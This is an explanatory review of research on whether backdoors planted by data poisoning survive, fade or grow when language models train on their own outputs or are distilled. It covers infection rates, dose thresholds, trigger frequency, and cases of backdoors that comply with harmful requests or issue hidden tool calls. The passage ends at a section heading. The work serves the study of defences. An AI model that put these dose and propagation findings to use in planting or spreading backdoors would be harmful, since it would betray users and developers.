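# Whether rare poisoned behaviors fade or grow when models are repeatedly trained on their own outputs

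## Backdoors, self-training loops and the loss of rare patterns

A backdoor is a behavior that someone plants in a machine-learning model by tampering with its training data, and that appears only when the input contains a particular word, phrase or context, called the trigger. Ordinary testing tends to miss backdoors because the model behaves as usual without the trigger. "Poisoned behavior" is a broader term for any behavior planted through the training data, with or without a trigger. Developers now train many language models partly on text from other language models, which raises the question of what happens to a backdoor over successive models. Suppose a chatbot answers normally unless a question contains a certain rare phrase. Its developer trains a successor on a million of its answers, trains the next model on a million of the successor's answers, and so on. After ten rounds, the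 phrase may have no effect, work as well as it did at the start, or work more reliably.

Backdoors of this kind are easy to build. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with poisoned documents scattered through the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). The trained models wrote gibberish after the trigger and coherent text otherwise. In a further experiment, the team planted a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, and measured its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the poisoned behavior. To test that the backdoor responded only to its specific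 trigger, they also checked that the model stayed in English when the trigger was missing and when the input contained a similar string instead.

### The loop and its variants

Synthetic data is training data that a model produced. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes how poisoned content could spread through it. One developer trains a model on a corpus that contains poisoned text. The same developer or another one collects queries from public datasets, real users or paid writers, has the poisoned model answer them, and trains a new model on the queries and answers. A self-training loop repeats this process, with each new model answering the queries used to train the next. Each pass through the loop is a generation.

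Loops differ in what goes into the next training set. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, separate replacement, where each generation trains only on the newest synthetic data, from accumulation, where the new data joins the original data and everything generated since. Between these lies mixing, in which every generation gets some synthetic data and some fresh real data. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write the mixture as

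$$\mathcal{D}_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,\mathcal{D}_0 + \lambda_t\, p_{\theta_t}$$

where $\mathcal{D}_0$ is the distribution of human data, $p_{\theta_t}$ is the distribution of the current model's outputs, and $\lambda_t$ is the synthetic share in round $t$. Setting $\lambda_t$ to 1 gives replacement.

Loops also differ in which model receives the training, and for backdoors this matters at least as much. Under restart, every generation begins from the same original model. Under carry-over, it begins from the weights that the previous generation ended with. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, point out that when they restart, nothing passes from one generation to the next except the synthetic dataset. So if the original model is clean, one generation whose data contains no poisoned example is enough to end the backdoor. Under carry-over the rule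 can sit in the weights through such a generation and act again later. (And if the original model is itself the poisoned one, restarting brings the backdoor back every time.)

### Model collapse

The main reason to expect a rare behavior to vanish comes from work on model collapse, the degradation of models trained recursively on model outputs. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., *Nature*, 2024), the standard account, describes two stages. In early collapse, the stage relevant to backdoors, a model loses information about the tails of the original distribution, meaning its rare patterns. In late collapse, it converges on a distribution that barely resembles the original, often with far less variance.

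They trace collapse to three sources of error that compound from one generation to the next. The model may be unable to represent the true distribution, training may fail to find the best representation even where one exists, and the sample is finite. They consider the finite sample the primary cause. A pattern with a probability of one in two million will appear on average 0.5 times in a million samples, and a successor cannot learn a pattern that is missing from its data. Random change caused by finite sampling is called drift. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, stresses that drift is not biased against rare forms. Their expected frequency stays the same from one generation to the next, but they are the most likely to disappear by chance.

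In a small language-model experiment in the *Nature* paper, Shumailov's team fine-tuned OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model from Meta, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. For each 64-token block of the training text, the fine-tuned model wrote the next 64 tokens, which produced an artificial dataset the size of the original. The next generation started again from a pretrained model and trained on that dataset. Performance fell when later training sets contained no original text, but the degradation was minor when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data. Over the generations, the models wrote more of the sequences that the first model rated as likely, but they also developed a tail of errors that the first model would never have produced. By generation nine, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colors.

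This result may not carry over to backdoors, for two reasons. First, the experiment measured perplexity, a score of how poorly a model predicts a text, over whole sequences, and did not track whether any particular rare pattern survived. Second, the prompts came from the original text in every generation, and only the continuations were synthetic, so the loop would have kept supplying any trigger in the original text at the same rate.

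In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) annotated 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of the term, some of them conflicting. Only one of the eight is the disappearance of rare real data, or tail loss. They note that in an earlier, 2023 version of the OPT-125m experiment, perplexity rose at first and then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's level, and they argue that this is not collapse under the tail-loss definition. Their larger objection is that many alarming results assume new data replaces old data after each model, while real developers do not delete their old data. They still accept that the threat to the tails is real.

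Researchers still disagreed in 2026 about whether collapse is inevitable. Xie and Hu say it is for models that train only on synthetic data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) disputes this for networks of models that learn from one another, where a model can learn from synthetic data alone without collapsing if its source stays tied to stable data. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, cites evidence that fresh or accumulated real data can stabilize a loop, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives continued use of human data as the standard remedy. However, Qiao and colleagues prove, in a simplified Gaussian model, that diversity shrinks to nothing even when data accumulates if a biased filter chooses which outputs to keep. Such a filter is one form of selection, meaning any step that makes some outputs more likely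 than others to enter the next training set.

The damage looks slow in models of more realistic size. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) ran three rounds on OLMo-2, an open model family, with a billion self-generated tokens per round and weights carried over. The 7-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, depending on how it was prompted, and the 13-billion-parameter model's fell from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. The decline was steady but left both models far from useless. However, these average scores can hide large changes in a pattern that occurs once in a thousand examples.

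### Overall frequency and conditional strength

A backdoor is a conditional rule (if the trigger appears, do this), and it can be very strong even if the trigger almost never appears. Tail loss concerns how often a pattern occurs overall, so the fact that self-training loops lose rare patterns doesn't establish that they lose backdoors.

Provided that the model never misbehaves without the trigger, the two quantities are linked by a simple product:

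$$\text{share of poisoned examples} = \text{trigger frequency} \times \text{attack success rate}$$

Two datasets can have the same share of poisoned examples and still train a successor model to respond to the trigger very differently, because a language model learns what tends to follow a given input. Trigger frequency here is the share of training examples whose input contains the trigger. In a million examples with a trigger frequency of 0.1% and a success rate of 90%, 1,000 contain the trigger and 900 of those have poisoned answers. With a trigger frequency of 1% and a success rate of 9%, 10,000 contain the trigger, of which 900 have poisoned answers and 9,100 have normal ones. Poisoned examples make up 0.09% of the data in both cases, but the trigger leads to the bad answer 90% of the time in the first dataset and 9% of the time in the second.

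A backdoor can work even when its examples are very rare in the training data as a whole. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size they tested produce gibberish in response to a trigger. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) reports the opposite result in image classifiers. The standard backdoors it tested had near-perfect success rates in the original "teacher" model, but almost never worked in a "student" model trained to imitate the teacher's outputs on clean images. The clean images never triggered the backdoors, so the student had no backdoor behavior to imitate. A different attack in the same paper did carry over, as long as the images used for imitation still contained the feature it depended on.

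### What has to happen in one generation

A backdoor passes through the data from one model to the next only if the trigger appears in the prompts, the poisoned answer survives sampling and filtering, and the next model learns to link the trigger to that answer from the examples that remain.

**The trigger enters the prompts.** How often this happens depends partly on who supplies the prompts, which the attacker usually doesn't control. Liang and colleagues searched large public collections of queries for the subjects of several poisoning attacks and found that between 0.00% and 0.24% of the queries touched on them. An arbitrary string of characters should be rarer still, unless someone inserts it deliberately. The frequency also depends on the design of the loop. Nakamura and colleagues started some of their generations from 64 tokens of real text and others from an empty prompt. Real text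 can bring in a trigger from outside in every generation, but with an empty prompt the model has to write the trigger itself before it can respond to it, so the trigger is as subject to drift as any other rare phrase.

When a backdoor succeeds 90% of the time, 100 of the 1,000 triggered prompts still get a normal answer. Sampling settings can shift this balance. Xie and Hu list low temperature, which makes a model's most likely outputs even more likely, among the practices that strip rare events from synthetic data. But once the trigger is present, the poisoned answer is the likely one, so a low temperature can make it more common. Suppose the choice between the answers came down to a single token, with probabilities of 90% and 10%. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would square both probabilities and rescale them, and the poisoned answer would then appear about 99% of the time. The same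 change would reduce a weak backdoor's success rate from 30% to about 16%.

The next step is filtering. A filter that discards high-perplexity text should catch random gibberish fairly easily, but there is no obvious reason it would catch a fluent answer to a request the model should have refused. Suppose a filter removes 800 of the 900 poisoned answers and none of the 100 normal ones. The successor then sees 100 of each, so it could learn to give the poisoned answer half the time instead of nine times in ten.

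**The next model learns the rule.** If training copied the data perfectly, the new success rate would equal the share of poisoned answers among the triggered examples that remain. In practice, a model may fail to learn a rule from a handful of examples, or it may always apply a rule that holds only nine times in ten. Carry-over changes this step because the new model starts out with the rule and keeps it unless training on the new data removes it.

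### Erasure, persistence or strengthening

One argument that backdoors fade is that poisoned examples are lost at each step. Ordinary prompts seldom contain the trigger, and filters remove some of the poisoned examples that remain. If each generation's data replaces the previous data and training restarts from a clean model, the backdoor is lost for good once a generation contains no poisoned examples. The near-zero attack success rates in the student image models fit this argument, although they come from one round of imitation, not a long loop.

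If a few hundred examples can install a backdoor, a loop that passes on a few hundred in each generation might keep it going indefinitely. The backdoor's success rate could then settle at a fixed point, a level that another generation leaves unchanged. The fixed point would be stable if nearby levels returned to it. A backdoor might also persist because each generation starts from the previous one's weights. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that a backdoor planted with 0.1% poisoned data survived several later stages of clean training, but those stages were the ordinary steps that turn a raw model into an assistant, not repeated training on the model's own outputs.

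A poisoned behavior grows only if some step favors the poisoned answer, such as a low sampling temperature, a filter that happens to select it more often, or a training method that rewards the model for moving further in the direction it has already taken. Roe and colleagues, who call the three outcomes decay, maintenance and amplification, saw reliable amplification when they repeatedly trained a model to prefer its own recent outputs and carried the weights over from round to round. But they studied general traits such as superstitious optimism, which can show up in any answer and need no trigger. Most of the evidence from more than one generation likewise concerns untriggered traits or rare data in general, rather than triggered backdoors. In a 2026 review of the field, Xie and Hu still listed the persistence of behavioral traits over repeated rounds of imitation as worth investigating.

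## How much poison one round of synthetic data carries

A poisoned model produces very little poisoned text when it answers ordinary prompts. The most direct evidence comes from Liang and colleagues, who planted various poisoned behaviors in an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-3, Meta's open model, and counted how many of its answers to ordinary prompts contained the poison.

### Infection rates

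To plant the backdoors, the team took a few thousand examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, poisoned 2% of them, and trained the model on the full set. They tried five published methods with different kinds of trigger, including a single rare word, a phrase giving the current year, and any mention of a chosen topic. With each method they planted three behaviors in turn: complying with harmful requests, answering negatively, and refusing to answer. They also ran attacks without a separate trigger, such as teaching the model a wrong value for the mathematical constant e. The poisoned models then answered prompts from parts of the same public datasets that the team had not used for training.

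Liang and colleagues call the share of synthetic answers with poisoned content the infection rate. In runs that varied the amount of poison in the original training data, they report an infection rate below 0.1%. But in their detailed results for 2% poisoning, the rate was below 0.1% for nine of the fifteen combinations of backdoor method and behavior, and between 0.12% and 0.45% for the other six. One version of the false-fact attack, which needed no trigger, reached 1.10%.

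In thirteen of the fifteen combinations, the poisoned model misbehaved on more than 84% of triggered inputs. One refusal backdoor succeeded on every triggered input, yet its refusals made up only 0.02% of the synthetic answers. When the success rate is close to 100%, the infection rate depends mostly on how often the trigger appears in the prompts.

For the same reason, poisoning more of the training data does not help an ordinary attack spread. Liang and colleagues argue that the infection rate would stay low even if the attacker poisoned 40% of the first model's training data, because the attacker does not control the prompts that others later give that model. More poison can raise the success rate to at most 100%, but it does not change the trigger frequency.

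However, a tiny percentage of a large dataset can still be a lot of examples. An infection rate of 0.1% would put 1,000 poisoned answers in a dataset of one million. The team found that only 0.24% of the queries in one public collection were relevant, but that was still about 2,250 of its 939,343 queries. Whether these counts matter depends on how many examples a model needs to learn the behavior. The infection rate also includes any answer with poisoned content, whether or not its prompt contained the trigger. A poisoned answer to an untriggered prompt may teach the next model to misbehave occasionally, but it doesn't teach the model to link the behavior to the trigger.

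Liang and colleagues fine-tuned a series of models, each on synthetic data from the one before, and plotted attack success rates over five generations. Under conventional poisoning, the rate dropped significantly after the first generation, the model trained on the original poisoned data. They don't make clear whether each generation started from the original weights or from the previous generation's, so the drop cannot be attributed to either setup in particular. The same paper also demonstrates an attack that overcomes this resistance.

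*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) measured how well backdoors survive a single round of distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. The teachers were six existing versions of Llama-2, an older Meta model, with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Each taught a clean Llama-2 student using prompts from Alpaca. The students complied with 0.7% to 5.7% of harmful requests with the trigger and 1.3% to 4.3% without it. The trigger raised compliance by at most three percentage points.

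Five of the six teachers had weak backdoors, with success rates between 10.3% and 36.7%, which gave their students little to copy. But the sixth teacher had a success rate of 93.3%, and its student's was only 2.0%. The backdoors mostly failed to transfer even though this form of distillation trains the student to match the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token, which provides more information than written answers alone. De Muri and colleagues attribute the failures to the prompts, since the trigger words appeared in only about 1% of Alpaca's instructions or in none.

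### When triggers reach the prompts

De Muri and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the prompts. They used a backdoor whose trigger was a combination of three tokens, and divided Alpaca into prompts that contained none of the tokens and prompts that contained at least one. They trained a student on the first group alone, then repeated the training with increasing amounts of the second. The backdoor's success rate in the student rose with the share of prompts containing a trigger token. This held for a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests and for one that made it answer in French.

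Most of the transfer came from prompts that contained exactly one of the three tokens. Such prompts rarely triggered the full backdoor, so the teacher's answers to them would usually have looked normal. But the token still shifted the teacher's probabilities slightly toward the poisoned behavior, and the student could learn that shift because it trained on the probabilities. A self-training loop that passes on only written answers would probably lose much of that shift.

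The team also ran this kind of backdoor with Llama-2 as both teacher and student and Alpaca as the source of prompts, which makes the result roughly comparable with the six older backdoors. The student complied with 25.3% of triggered harmful requests, against 5.1% without the trigger. For answering in French, the figures were 62.8% and 1.9%. (The teachers here were stronger than most of the earlier ones, which accounts for some of the gain.)

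In one case the behavior spread beyond its trigger. A student from the Qwen2.5 family complied with 63.3% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and 45.3% when it was absent, although its teacher had complied with only 4.3% without the trigger. Most of what survived was a general willingness to comply rather than the triggered behavior the attacker planted. The attack success rate of 63.3% can't distinguish between the two on its own, so it needs to be read alongside the false-trigger rate, the share of inputs without the trigger that produce the poisoned behavior.

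### A teacher that scores the student's own text

Much smaller numbers of triggered prompts were enough in Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*. In on-policy distillation the student writes the answers, and the teacher supplies the probabilities that it would have given to each possible next token along the way. Training reduces the gap between the two models:

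$$\text{loss} = \operatorname{average}_{x,\,y}\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(S_1 \,\|\, T_1) + \dots + \mathrm{KL}(S_n \,\|\, T_n)}{n}$$

Here $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is the student's $n$-token answer. $S_k$ and $T_k$ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher assign to every candidate for token $k$, based on the prompt and the answer so far. The term $\mathrm{KL}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.

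Fu and colleagues tested four pairs of models, in which the students had 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. Every teacher had a backdoor that worked on at least 85% of triggered inputs and appeared on no more than 10% of clean ones. The students were never shown a poisoned answer, but when 0.5% of the prompts contained the trigger, their attack success rates ranged from 31.7% to 71.7%. When 2% did, several students passed 60% and the highest reached 89.2%.

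These results seem to conflict with the six backdoors that barely transferred through Alpaca, where trigger words appeared in about 1% of the prompts. The difference is probably due to the kind of prompt that contained the trigger. Fu and colleagues built their triggered prompts the same way as the ones that had planted the backdoor in the teacher, so each could elicit the backdoored behavior. When a trigger word appears in Alpaca by chance, it is usually in a harmless request, where a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests has no visible effect. Trigger frequency therefore predicts transfer only if the triggered prompts can elicit the behavior.

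The team then compared on-policy distillation with three other methods. A 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model was both teacher and student, and 2% of the prompts contained a trigger.

| Method | What the student learns from | Attack success rate | False-trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | Its own answers, with the teacher's probabilities | 89.2% | 15.8% |
| Sequence-level distillation | The teacher's written answers | 56.7% | 6.7% |
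| Standard knowledge distillation | The teacher's answers and probabilities | 61.7% | 8.3% |
| Offline reverse-KL distillation | The teacher's answers and probabilities, with the on-policy formula | 53.3% | 16.7% |

On-policy distillation clearly transferred the most, but its false-trigger rate was also high and varied a lot. The results for the other three methods are too close to rank, given their margins of error.

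The sequence-level distillation row is the most useful for self-training loops because, like most such loops, it trains on written answers alone. It shows that text can carry a backdoor quite well if the trigger is in 2% of the prompts, although the backdoor's success rate fell from at least 85% in the teacher to 56.7% in the student.

Filtering out harmful answers did not stop the transfer in on-policy distillation. Fu and colleagues suspected that a student might occasionally write a harmful answer by chance, and that the teacher's scores would then reinforce it. To test this, they removed every harmful student answer before the teacher scored the rest. The success rate still rose with the share of triggered prompts, much as it had without the filter.

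This can happen because the formula uses the probability the teacher gives to every token in the vocabulary at each position, including tokens the student did not write. If the student starts to refuse a triggered request, the teacher's probabilities can still favor the opening words of a compliant answer, and training moves the student toward them. In a further test, the team gave the student the same averaged probabilities for the triggered and clean versions of each prompt. The student then behaved almost the same with and without the trigger, which is strong evidence that the difference in the teacher's probabilities passed on the backdoor.

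For this reason, the filtering result may not apply to loops where the next model trains only on text. In those loops, removing all the poisoned answers also removes the examples that link the trigger to the behavior. Some traits can pass through seemingly unrelated text, but the filtering test does not show that this backdoor would.

### A threshold in visual models

Low trigger frequencies had much less effect in *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study by many of the same researchers. The researchers used on-policy distillation on models that take images as well as text. The teachers had learned to refuse to respond when an image contained a particular visual pattern, and the researchers varied the share of the students' training images that contained it.

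In several of the six teacher-student pairs, the backdoor did not appear until a fairly high share of the images contained the trigger. With 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 models as teacher and student, the backdoor's success rate was zero when up to 5% of the images were triggered, 3.9% at 7.5%, and 99.1% at 10%. For a student with a larger LLaVA teacher, the success rate stayed at zero up to 10% and reached 99.4% at 12.5%. The most sensitive pair, from the InternVL2.5 family, had a success rate of 34.7% at 2.5% and 97.5% at 5%.

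Runs close to the threshold could end very differently. For one pair of Qwen2.5-VL models with 7.5% triggered images, the average over three runs was 66.5%, with a standard deviation of 57.6 points. That spread is consistent with two runs near 100% and one near zero.

Fu and colleagues explain the jump as a feedback loop within training. At first the student almost never refuses, so the teacher's scores have few refusals to reinforce. As refusals slowly become more common, the scores reinforce them faster. The timing of the jump supports this explanation. With the pattern in 15% of the images, one student's success rate was low early in training and then approached 100% within the first 300 steps.

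The thresholds therefore depend partly on when training stops. The team measured four of the pairs after 400 steps and the two InternVL2.5 pairs after 100, so a success rate of zero may mean that the backdoor had not emerged yet. The thresholds also need not hold for text models, where 0.5% triggered prompts had already produced success rates above 30%.

### Models that write their own prompts

In all of these experiments, the prompts came from a source other than the model. If a model also writes the prompts for its successor, the trigger can enter the next dataset only if the model produces it. No experiment here measures this in a training loop, but Hasan and Hossain (2026) tested something close to it in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*. To find backdoors in downloaded models without knowing the trigger, they give a model an ordinary prompt,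 feed its answer back as the next prompt, and repeat this for up to ten steps. The model keeps no memory of earlier steps, and its weights do not change.

They fine-tuned six open models of 3 billion to 15 billion parameters and started twenty chains from each, with prompts such as a request for a joke or a question about making coffee. The backdoor activated in 23 of the 120 chains (19.2%) and in five of the six models. When they repeated the starting prompt instead of feeding back the answers, it activated for only one of the 120 combinations of model and prompt. That prompt was a request for help with lost credentials, close to the subject of most of the planted triggers, and it also activated the backdoor at the first step of one of the 23 chains. In the other 22, the backdoor was triggered by text the model had written itself.

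In one chain, a conversation about Python programming turned into a request for database credentials, and the backdoor activated at the next step. So a backdoored model can drift toward its own trigger, at least under these conditions.

The conditions strongly favored the backdoor, however. Of the 2,000 fine-tuning examples, 1,600 (80%) contained a trigger, and the models went through the dataset ten times. The triggers were natural requests, such as asking for login details or bank account information, which a conversation about computers might reach anyway. A conversation would be much less likely to drift to an arbitrary string of characters that appeared in 0.1% of the training data. Even with such heavy poisoning, the backdoor activated in 23 of 1,067 steps (about 2.2%), and never in Google's Gemma-3.

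Triggers also did not come back in proportion to their frequency in training. Requests for credentials and similar data made up 1,435 of the 1,600 triggered examples but only 15 of the 23 activations. Requests involving data breaches made up just 19 examples but three activations, and five of the eleven categories never appeared among the activations. With only 23 activations these shares are rough, but they suggest that a trigger's closeness to ordinary conversation matters as well as its frequency. A loop that generated its own prompts might therefore preserve a topical trigger at a low level while losing an arbitrary one, but the experiment did not include training a second model to test this. The method also raised two false alarms, both on an untampered Llama-3.2 model that had mentioned surveillance in a harmless context.

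### From one round to many

A single round measures one step of a process that may behave differently at the next step. If $s_t$ is the attack success rate in generation $t$ and $f_t$ is the trigger frequency in the prompts used to train its successor, the process has roughly the form

$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t, f_t)$$

where $F$ depends on the models, the training method and the amount of data. The comparison of distillation methods supplies one value for training on written answers: with a trigger frequency of 2%, a success rate of at least 85% became 56.7%.

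If every later generation kept the same fraction, which is at most two-thirds, the success rate would be about 38% after the second round, 25% after the third, and below 2% after the tenth. But the teacher in that experiment had a strong backdoor, and nobody repeated the test with a teacher at 57%. A student might learn a weaker rule less faithfully, so the backdoor would fade faster. The backdoor might also level off at a lower rate. In the visual models, a small change in trigger frequency or training time made the difference between almost no transfer and nearly complete transfer, which is another reason not to project a smooth curve from one point.

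The trigger frequency is easier to project if the prompts come from outside the loop. A developer who keeps drawing prompts from the same source will find the trigger in about the same share of them each round, however strong or weak the backdoor has become. If the model writes the prompts, that share can change as the model changes, and the first round gives little indication of the share in later rounds.

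One round can guarantee that the backdoor disappears only if the synthetic data contains no trace of it and the next model starts from clean weights and trains on that data alone. A low but nonzero infection rate doesn't guarantee this.

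## How many poisoned examples bring the behavior back

To find out how many poisoned examples it takes to teach a model a behavior, researchers train many copies of the model with different numbers of them and plot the attack success rate against that number. For backdoors, this dose-response curve is usually S-shaped. The success rate barely changes at small doses, climbs steeply over a narrow range, and then levels off.

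### A near-constant count

Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a poisoning attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the data. They trained models of four sizes on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest got more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained separate models of the two smallest sizes on half and twice that amount. For each combination of model size and amount of text, they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents with three random seeds each, for a total of 72 models.

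The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and the amount of clean text made little difference. The team counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger, and in these models it rose by more than 200.

The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where the datasets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, learned to switch to German after a trigger more than 80% of the time once the data contained between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whatever the size of the dataset. For a backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests, the team fitted this curve:

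$$\text{attack success rate} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

Here $n$ is the size of the dataset and $k$ is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, the number of poisoned examples needed for a 50% success rate rises only from about 17 to about 20 when the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit the same results about as well.

Training settings changed the number of poisoned examples needed far more than clean data did. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) sixteenfold cut the number needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. Putting many poisoned examples in the same batch (the group of examples used for one update) made each one less effective. The team suspects that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data.

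These results cover three fairly simple behaviors: writing gibberish, switching language and complying with harmful requests. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviors need more examples, and later experiments have found a wide range of thresholds. *SilentCall* (2026) planted backdoors that make an AI agent issue hidden tool calls. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) planted backdoors in LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train while the original model stays fixed. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used the length of the input as the trigger. In *Poisoning the Genome*, Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) taught a DNA model to write an endless run of the letter A after a particular 19-letter sequence.

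| Backdoor | Poisoned examples and result |
|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger, models trained from scratch | 100 failed, 250 worked |
| Switch to German, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 to 90 gave more than 80% success |
| LoRA adapter, 1.5-billion-parameter model | Reliable from 23 |
| LoRA adapter, 7-billion-parameter model | Reliable from 15 or fewer |
| Input length as trigger | 90 gave 91% success |
| Hidden tool calls, Qwen3-4B | None worked below 750, common from about 1,000 |
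| Run of A's, 7-billion-parameter DNA model | 860 gave 11.8% success, 1,720 gave 76.0% |

These thresholds differ by a factor of more than 40, and the cause is unclear because the experiments used different models, triggers, behaviors, training methods and definitions of success. Still, an infection rate of 0.1% would put 1,000 poisoned answers into a million-example dataset, which is more than most of these thresholds if those answers follow the trigger.

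The experiments with hidden tool calls provide the clearest evidence that the number of poisoned examples predicts a backdoor better than their share of the data. Across 161 training runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those examples made up 49% of the data. Near the threshold, whether a run reached the 90% success rate that counted as a working backdoor depended on the random seed. If the number of poisoned examples in a training loop stays near the threshold, the model could therefore lose the behavior in one run and keep it in another.

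Having many poisoned examples is not always enough, however. Koilakos and colleagues trained a second DNA model from scratch, and one of its three backdoors never worked, even when poisoned sequences made up 2% of the training data. The other two worked at under 1%. The failed trigger ended in the third most common token in the data, which appeared about 31 million times with ordinary continuations and roughly 27,000 times with poisoned ones. If language models behave similarly, an attacker must choose between a rare trigger, which is easy to install but seldom appears in the prompts that train the next model, and a common one, which appears often but has ordinary uses that compete with the poison.

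### When clean data strengthens the poison

If only the count matters, clean data should be neutral. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where it made a backdoor much stronger. (The name refers to the belief in homeopathy that diluting a remedy makes it more potent.)

In the main experiment, the researchers told Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The 5,000 resulting lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A copy trained on the combined lists answered 72.0% of ordinary questions in German when the prompt contained the name Michael, and none when it didn't.

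Extra training time does not explain why the large mixture produced German, because training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps produced none. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones produced German in at most 4.0% of answers. When the researchers held the dataset at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share, the rate of German answers was zero at both ends of the range and peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned. A second set of runs reached only 36.7% at that share, so the height of the peak is uncertain.

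This experiment relies on subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from data that seems unrelated to it. But Clarke and colleagues found a similar effect without a teacher. They paired the name Michael with 600 answers that gave outdated 19th-century bird names. Models trained only on these examples adopted a 19th-century persona in at most 10.0% of their answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 examples with other users and current bird names raised this to 71.9% for Qwen3-8B and 77.3% for Google's Gemma-3-4b-it. These figures are probably too high. Another language model judged the answers, and a human check of 220 it had marked as 19th-century found a coherent persona in only 55.5%. However, an error of that size is too small to explain the increase.

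The proposed explanation is that the name Michael and the number task always appear together in the poisoned data, so the data doesn't show which of them goes with German. The task takes up most of the prompt and the name is only one word, so the easiest adjustment is to link German to the task. The student then shows almost none of the behavior in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks it to continue a list. The student can learn from other users' clean lists that the task alone does not go with German, which leaves the name as the cue.

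They express this as a simple regression model:

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

$L$ is the share of the teacher's trait that the student shows in conversations containing the trigger, $n_p$ is the number of poisoned examples, and $n_c$ is the number of clean ones. $q$ measures how closely the clean data match the poisoned task, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task without the trigger. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and $c$ is much larger. With the paper's illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L \approx 0.03$. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises $L$ to 0.76. Clean data cannot raise $L$ above $1/(1 + c/n_p)$, which is 0.77 here.

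The model fits the finding that the clean data has to resemble the poison. When general instructions and answers replaced all the clean number lists, the rate of German answers went back to zero. Clean data from a self-training loop would often resemble the poison, because the same model answers triggered and untriggered prompts in the same style. The many normal answers in such a dataset may therefore help the next model learn the trigger, although Clarke and colleagues did not test a loop.

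### Handwritten digits

An experiment with a small image classifier shows two effects of clean data. Clarke and colleagues first trained the classifier to recognize handwritten digits. They then fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, all falsely labeled as 7 and marked with a white patch in one corner as the trigger, together with 2,000 correctly labeled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9.

The patch made the classifier answer 7 on only 9.8% of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, which the researchers had never poisoned. After they added 9,000 correctly labeled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, the rate rose to 60.5%. Without the patch, the classifier mistook at most 0.3% of these digits for a 7. Adding the same number of extra 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s lowered the rate to 6.2%, so the increase did not come from having more data. Every run also had the same number of training steps.

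The classifier almost always labeled patched 0s to 4s as 7, with or without clean data. But when the clean 0s to 4s were missing, it also labeled 83.5% of unpatched 0s to 4s as 7, because it had learned to call those digits 7 whatever was in the corner. Including the clean images removed these errors, so the classifier called these digits 7 only when the patch was present.

Clean data also confined a language model's misbehavior to the trigger. After training on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice with no trigger, Qwen3-8B gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to 19.0% to 25.0% of general questions. In other runs, the researchers added an instruction to be malicious to the same number of examples as a trigger, and mixed in 30,000 ordinary examples. The rate was 49.4% to 54.2% with the instruction and 3.3% to 5.4% without it, and the latter was about the same as the original model's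 rate. General instruction data was enough here. Poison that already works on its own seems to need less closely matched clean data to make it depend on a trigger.

### The minimum dose

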